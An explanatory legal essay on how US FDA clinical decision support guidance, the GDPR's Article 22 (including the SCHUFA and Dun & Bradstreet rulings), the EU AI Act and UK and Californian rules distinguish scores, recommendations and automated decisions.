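In American medicine, the term "clinical decision support" has legal consequences. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software for diagnosis or treatment. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document, explains the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

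1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

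The third criterion uses "recommendation" in an unusual way. FDA has mainly applied the term to software that gives a doctor a list of options, which may be in order of priority. Such software can be exempt. An output that names one specific treatment is a "directive" and fails the criterion, so the software remains a device.

### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 revision

FDA's September 2022 guidance, reproduced by the company Innolitics, treated a risk probability for a particular disease as a specific output, so even a risk score failed the third criterion. FDA was concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. It argued that people are more likely to accept a suggestion without considering other information when they see a single answer than when they see a list.

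In a webinar transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), an official applied this reasoning even to the output "do nothing", saying that on its own it sounded like a single directive. When another questioner asked about two well-known risk scores, the official replied that, under a separate policy, FDA did not intend to enforce its device rules for simple calculations that clinicians routinely use. A familiar risk calculator could therefore legally be a device without FDA requiring its maker to do anything.

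The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a slightly corrected version on 29 January. It did not seek public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The revision dropped the statement about risk scores, as the law firm McDermott notes in *FDA loosens the reins*. It also dropped the argument that a single answer makes automation bias more likely.

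| | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score for a disease | Fails the third criterion | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for some scores |
| One recommended action | Fails the third criterion | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| List of options | Can be exempt | Can be exempt |
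| Urgent decision | Fails the third and fourth criteria | Fails the fourth criterion |
| Explanation of the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in detail that suits the user |

Where FDA chooses not to enforce its rules, the software is still legally a device, and the agency could change its policy without a new law.

Whether the FDA regulates software now depends more on the time frame than on the form of the output. The FDA does not intend to regulate software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it still oversees the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It also does not intend to regulate software that estimates the risk of dying within a year of a lung transplant, but it does oversee software that guides an immediate response to near real-time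 measurements.

This distinction makes sense because a doctor in an emergency has little time to check anything. But people also defer to advice when nothing is urgent, as Virginia's sentencing judges seem to have done.

The wording of an output can affect a product's regulatory status. In the 2022 webinar, FDA classed cancer software as a device if it used a diagnosis and biopsy result to identify a specific chemotherapy drug. The 2026 guidance lists a tool as potentially exempt if it uses the same kind of information to show a doctor that the patient belongs to the group a drug is approved for. The second output describes the patient rather than naming a drug, but a doctor could easily read both as suggesting the same treatment.

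It can also be hard to say when "only one option" is appropriate. FDA's webinar slides, *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), list a treatment plan for a specific patient among the outputs that fail. The 2026 examples of software that FDA does not intend to regulate include a treatment plan for cognitive impairment and a tool that directs people with chronic back pain either to conservative care or to a surgical specialist. Two people with the same back pain could reasonably want different treatment if one is more afraid of surgery, and software that gives both the same answer makes that judgement for them.

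### Whether clinicians can review the basis

The fourth criterion is whether clinicians can question the output. FDA recommends that developers identify the intended patients, the inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data about the patient. In the 2026 version, FDA also recommends that developers avoid overloading clinicians and put the most useful information first.

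This criterion can cover products that seem harmless. FDA gives the example of software that ranks several treatments for depression, which is a device even though it offers a choice, because it does not provide the full studies behind the ranking or show which of those studies best match the patient. FDA may choose not to take enforcement action against a tool that recommends a single antibiotic if the doctor can see how the tool reached its recommendation.

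Access to the underlying records may have helped Allegheny County's child-welfare workers catch wrong scores. But most of the volunteers who followed a false diagnosis in the life-support simulator had not checked it properly, though they had the chance. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their product meets the criterion, but the criterion concerns what the developer intends, so a product could meet it even if busy doctors seldom opened the explanation.

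The FDA also does not specifically ask developers to explain how they weighed one kind of error against another. A doctor could know every input and the model's accuracy but still not know why the warning appears at 20 per cent instead of 30.

### A labelling test

The answers to five questions are a better guide to a tool's likely influence than the label "decision support". The questions are inferred from the studies of courts, hospitals and lenders and are not an established legal or scientific standard.

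1. **Does the output name or imply an action?** A colour implies one if staff have a rule about what to do when they see it. Even a blank can imply one, like the empty box in Virginia.
2. **Who set the cut-off, and on what view of costs?** A cut-off of 24 per cent, for example, implies that a missed event is about 3.2 times as bad as a needless intervention. If the maker cannot explain why that ratio is reasonable, the user has no reason to adopt it.
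3. **What happens by default?** A recommendation has more force if the action goes ahead unless someone stops it.
4. **Must users justify an override?** Written reasons and a supervisor's approval both make following the tool easier than rejecting it.
5. **How often do users depart from it?** The answer needs a comparison with people who have not seen the output, as in the Dane County trial.

The table applies the questions to three outputs.

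| | "22 per cent" | A red band | "Detain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names or implies an action | Names none, but may imply one to a reader with a fixed cut-off | Implies one, especially if a protocol says how to respond | Names one |
| Who set the cut-off | The reader, unless the organisation has its own | The designers or the organisation | The designers, a court or a legislature |
| What happens by default | Usually whatever would have happened without the tool | Depends on whether red triggers an alert or an order | Depends on whether the person stays in jail unless a judge acts |
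| Whether an override needs a reason | There is no recommendation to override | Depends on whether staff must record why they did not respond | Depends on the court's rules |
| How to measure departures | Compare decisions with and without the number | Count red cases without the expected response, and compare with similar cases where staff saw no colour | Count releases, and compare with similar cases where judges saw no recommendation |
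| A fair description | Analysis only, if no cut-off or rule comes with it | Often an implicit recommendation | A recommendation |

"Analysis only" describes the form of the first output, not the size of its effect. Anaesthetists in Utrecht saw a percentage without a recommended action, but it probably contributed to a large change in their prescribing.

The red band is the hardest to classify because its meaning depends on each hospital's rules. One hospital may use it only to draw attention to an unusual reading, while another requires a nurse who sees it to call a doctor or write down why not. The second hospital is using the band as a recommendation, even if the supplier sold both hospitals the same "analysis only" product. A buyer therefore needs to apply the test to the hospital's own rules as well as to the software, and repeat it when those rules change.

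## When the law treats a score as the decision

In the European Union (EU), a credit agency that sends banks a percentage may legally be making the lending decision, even if it calls its product "analysis only" because the banks choose whom to lend to. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement, and since 2023 the calculation of a score can count as one. The EU's 2024 AI Act uses a different test, based mainly on what a company designed its system to do and much less on whether people follow the output.

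### The elements of Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article therefore applies only if there is a decision, no human played a real part in it, and it has such effects.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Its recitals, which help courts interpret the rules, say that a decision "may include a measure" and give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

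The word "solely" seems to exclude most of the tools that courts, hospitals and banks use, because a person makes the decision after seeing the output. A loan officer who reads a poor score, examines the applicant's accounts and approves the loan anyway has clearly played a part in the decision, but one who clicks "confirm" on every refusal probably has not. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

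The effects need not involve large sums. One of the leading cases began when a phone company refused a contract worth €10 a month.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, reads Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. People subject to such decisions are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

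### A refused loan in Germany

The CJEU set out this reading in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after the credit agency involved. SCHUFA, a private German company, predicts how likely people are to do things such as repay a loan, by comparing them with groups who have similar characteristics. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her.

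OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only sent information to its customers, who made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

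SCHUFA's argument has some merit. The agency did not recommend an action and had no power to refuse a loan, and two banks could reasonably make opposite decisions based on the same probability.

The CJEU was concerned that people would lose legal protection if only the bank's refusal could be a decision. OQ could not have demanded an explanation of the logic from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision. The bank would have had a duty to explain it, but a bank generally does not know how the agency calculated the score. The other safeguards in Article 22 would not have applied to scoring either.

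In December 2023 the court held that producing the probability is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The table shows how the court applied each element.

| Element | How it applied to the score |
|---|---|
| A decision | The word is broad enough to cover a calculated probability of repayment |
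| Solely automated | SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling |
| Significant effects | A poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases |

The court's boldest step was to apply "solely" to SCHUFA's calculation rather than the bank's refusal. The mere presence of a bank employee therefore could not make the process less automated. The employee's behaviour matters only to whether the score affects applicants enough to count as a decision. It does if she almost always refuses people with poor scores, even if she reads every file, but it may not if she usually reaches her own conclusion.

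An agency's legal duties therefore depend on how its customers use its scores. Suppose it sends the same score to two banks, one of which rejects every applicant below a cut-off while the other treats the score as a minor factor. The agency has made a decision in the first case but probably not in the second, and it may not know how each bank uses the score. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, read the judgment as placing the duties of Article 22 on the agency when lenders rely heavily on its scores. A cautious agency would then have to find out how its customers use them, or treat every score as a decision. That is a burden, but the agency is the only company that can explain or correct the model.

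### Evidence that a bank "draws strongly" on a score

As a comment on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU treated the score as a decision because of the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU did not set a minimum percentage, so it is unclear whether 80 per cent would be enough. The same reasoning would be harder to apply to US mortgage lenders, who denied about 60 per cent of applications that lacked a positive software finding.

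A high refusal rate can also make a score seem more influential than it is. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with poor scores. If it would have refused 60 of them without the score, then the score changed the outcome for 35 of the other 40, or 88 per cent. But if the applicants' bank statements were so bad that the bank would have refused 94 anyway, the score changed the outcome for only 1 of the other 6, or 17 per cent. The refusal rate is 95 per cent in both cases, but the bank clearly depends on the score only in the first.

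Several kinds of evidence would help a court to tell these cases apart:

- **The bank's rules and software settings.** A rule that rejects everyone below a certain score is close to conclusive, particularly if no employee sees the application.
- **Decisions on either side of a cut-off.** If the bank refuses 95 per cent of applicants just below a score and 30 per cent just above it, the score is probably responsible.
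- **Overrides.** A bank that often approves people with poor scores, and records why, has a good argument that it doesn't draw strongly on them.
- **Decisions without the score.** The bank could have staff assess a sample of applications with the score hidden, then compare the results.

A court can interpret a jump at a cut-off more easily than a researcher can. The researcher has to separate the score's effect from that of other rules that start at the same point, while the court only needs to know whether the bank relies on the score. A manager who distrusts the score but must refuse everyone below 600 still relies on it.

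The bank holds most of this evidence, while an applicant may have nothing but a refusal letter. Data protection authorities are better placed to get it, because the GDPR lets them demand the information they need from the companies they investigate. A scoring agency might try to protect itself by telling banks not to rely on its score alone. Under the CJEU's reasoning, that instruction should matter only if banks obey it. The warnings that Wisconsin's Supreme Court ordered in *Loomis* are a reason to doubt that a written caution changes decisions by itself.

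It is also unclear what happens when a bank refuses almost everyone with a poor score but examines everyone with a good score by hand. The finding in SCHUFA concerned poor scores, so the bank seems to draw strongly on the score when it refuses people who scored poorly. An applicant with a good score whom the bank refuses for another reason has a weaker case against the agency.

The ruling did not make credit scoring illegal. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the Wiesbaden court, which was to decide whether German law provides an exemption. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of a probability but not its creation.

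### What the applicant can ask

The CJEU returned to credit scores in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found, through an automated assessment, that she could not be relied on to pay. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that anything more was a trade secret.

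The information the agency gave CK also appeared to be wrong, because it indicated that her credit was very good, although the operator had rejected her for poor credit. An expert advised the Vienna court hearing the case that CK needed the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check these, the agency would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated in the six months before and after hers.

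The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell a person to what extent different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot give trade secrets priority as a general rule.

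The form of the output affects how easily a company can give such an explanation. Suppose an agency predicts a 9 per cent chance that an applicant will default, and would have predicted 7 per cent if she had not missed one payment. Her bank refuses anyone above 8 per cent. She most needs to know that the bank refused her because of the missed payment. But the agency can calculate that the missed payment added 2 percentage points and may not know the bank's cut-off, while the bank may not know how much the missed payment mattered. If the agency had sent a risk category or a recommendation to refuse, it would have set the cut-off itself and could explain the whole result.

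She would not learn from either version why the cut-off was 8 per cent. That cut-off implies, by the formula C1/(C1 + C2), that a default is 11.5 times as bad as refusing a good borrower. The "principles actually applied" could include that ratio, but the judgment does not mention choices of this kind.

The 2025 ruling extends SCHUFA in practice from bank loans to an ordinary phone contract. It is weaker evidence of how much reliance on a score is enough to make the score the decision, because the Vienna court asked only about the explanation and the CJEU assumed that the case involved an automated decision.

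### The AI Act starts from the system's purpose

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses of AI that the Act treats as high-risk, including judging whether individuals are creditworthy, assessing the risk that someone will reoffend, and assisting judges. High-risk systems are legal, but the companies that supply them have extra duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) says these include risk management, technical documentation, a formal assessment before sale and registration in an EU database. The organisations that use the systems, which the Act calls deployers, must assign competent people to oversee them and must inform those affected.

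The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the European Commission, the EU's executive, give the most detailed account of how to classify a system. The Commission says that human involvement cannot take a system off the high-risk list, because it does not change what the system is for. A supplier therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules merely by requiring a person to approve each result. Those rules themselves require human oversight.

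Suppliers can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3) for a listed system that does not materially influence decisions and meets one of four conditions. For each condition, the table shows what qualifies and what does not, using examples from the draft guidelines or close paraphrases of their rules.

| Condition | May qualify | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Giving documents a score, or marking them "useful" or "less useful" |
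| It improves the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different answer |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking whether officials' completed decisions were consistent | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| It prepares for an assessment | Finding the laws relevant to a benefits claim | Evaluating the claim or recommending a result |

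In these examples, a system that assesses an individual case loses the exemption for preparatory work even if it recommends no action, so the exemption does not depend on the usual distinction between a score and a recommendation. In the four-stage model, information acquisition can often be exempt, but information analysis of the individual case generally cannot. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that answers an official's questions about a benefits claim. The chatbot can be exempt if it only reports facts, such as the claimant's age, but it is high-risk if it gives legal answers about that claimant's eligibility, even though the official remains responsible for the decision.

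The boundary is not always convincing. The Commission would exempt software that summarises medical reports for an official who must also review the relevant information in the reports. But a summary that leaves out a symptom could change the result more than a score the official ignores. The draft also states that specific recommendations and evaluations play a "decisive role", although judges and other users often reject them.

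Assuming that a system influences decisions is more practical than measuring its influence, because a supplier must classify the system before selling it, when nobody has made any decisions with it. Waiting for evidence such as refusal rates would leave the first applicants unprotected. The drawback is that the rules also cover systems that turn out to have little effect.

The four conditions rarely matter for risk scores about people, because a listed system that profiles people is never exempt. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as someone's finances, health, reliability or behaviour. Predicting that a borrower will default or a defendant will reoffend is a clear example. The exemption is more useful for software that files or translates documents.

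Suppliers decide for themselves whether they qualify, but must document their reasons and register the system. Authorities can reclassify it and fine a supplier that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Under the draft guidelines, suppliers also cannot avoid the rules by dividing the work between programs. If one module calculates a probability, another applies a cut-off and a third drafts the refusal, the three count as one system.

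### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system provides information or recommendations for a human decision. Since information includes bare numbers, the article covers possible over-reliance on a score as well as on a recommendation. This fits Green and Chen's finding that a probability changed how people weighed risk.

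Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 applies even when the decision is not solely automated, so it could help someone whose loan officer considered a score alongside other evidence.

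It may not help OQ, however. In one of the Commission's examples, a credit agency runs a scoring system and shares the scores with lenders. The agency is the deployer, but the lender makes the final decision, and Article 86 concerns decisions that the deployer makes. This could reopen the gap that the CJEU closed in SCHUFA. A court might close it again by treating the score as the agency's decision, but SCHUFA was about the GDPR and does not settle the meaning of the AI Act.

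### One borrower under both laws

Suppose a credit agency's AI system predicts a 9 per cent chance that a borrower will default on a mortgage. The agency could send the bank that figure, the label "high risk" or the recommendation "refuse". The table shows when each would count as an automated decision by the agency, and why the AI Act covers all three.

| What the bank receives | Article 22 applies to the agency if the bank | Why the system is on the AI Act's list |
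|---|---|---|
| "9 per cent" | Refuses almost everyone above some figure, such as 8 per cent | It produces a credit score, which can be a number |
| "High risk" | Refuses almost everyone in that band | It produces a credit score, which can be a label |
| "Refuse" | Accepts almost every recommendation to refuse | It evaluates whether the borrower is creditworthy |

The agency cannot escape either law by changing the form of its output. Under Article 22, the form changes what a court would look for. A percentage becomes "insufficient" only when someone chooses a cut-off, so if the agency gave a percentage, OQ's lawyers would need to find the bank's cut-off. With the other two outputs, the agency has already chosen one. Under the AI Act, the form makes no difference in this example, because all three outputs involve profiling.

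One law can still apply without the other. If the bank approves half of the people whom the agency labels "high risk", Article 22 may not apply to the agency, but its system is still high-risk under Annex III. The European Commission does not count leisure loans, such as a loan for a holiday, or premium credit cards as essential services. A system intended only for those would therefore be outside this part of Annex III, but Article 22 might still apply if a refusal affected the borrower seriously enough. Systems that assess only companies are also outside this part of Annex III.

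The AI Act also covers only software that meets its definition of AI. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), a companion document on general principles, notes that not every automated decision-making system meets this definition. A simple program that adds up fixed points might therefore fall outside the Act but still make an automated decision under the GDPR.

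### Later deadlines and a draft that is not final

For now, Article 22 matters more to borrowers than the AI Act, because it already applies and the Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), it postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

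The dates are fixed whether or not the technical standards are ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. A company that follows these standards can presume it meets the matching legal requirements, so without them it has to work out more for itself.

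Systems already on the market before the new dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, though a stricter rule applies to systems meant for public authorities. A bank could therefore use a credit model released in 2027 for years without these rules applying, while a competitor's similar model released in 2028 would be covered from the start. This gives suppliers a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, including some that might make a model more accurate.

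Article 86 has not been postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. A borrower probably could not use it before December 2027.

The Commission also published its draft classification guidelines more than three months late, on 19 May 2026, because it was taking account of comments, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft in November. The final version could change some of the boundaries, and courts will not have to follow it.

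The Omnibus that took effect in July did not change Article 22. In November 2025, the Commission separately proposed rewriting the article so that a company could use the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. This would make automated lending easier to justify, but it would not settle how strongly a bank must rely on a score before the score counts as a decision.

### Human involvement in Britain and California

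The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act limits the general ban to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations can automate other significant decisions if they tell people, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

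British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it. The Act's wording allows them to find that a loan officer who reads the whole file is meaningfully involved, even if she refuses everyone with a poor score. It also allows them to find that someone who never departs from a score is not meaningfully involved.

California's privacy regulator has more specific rules, which businesses must follow from January 2027. They cover automated technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions. They do not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The state's privacy law exempts much of the personal data that federal financial law already covers, so the rules may affect fewer decisions by lenders than by landlords or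 employers.

California's test therefore depends on how the reviewer works, while SCHUFA's depends on how often the result follows the score. Suppose a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each file, has full authority and still refuses 97 of 100 applicants with poor scores. She seems to satisfy California's test, but in the EU the score could still be the decision. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each file and approves half of those applicants more or less at random would fail California's test, though she hardly relies on the score.
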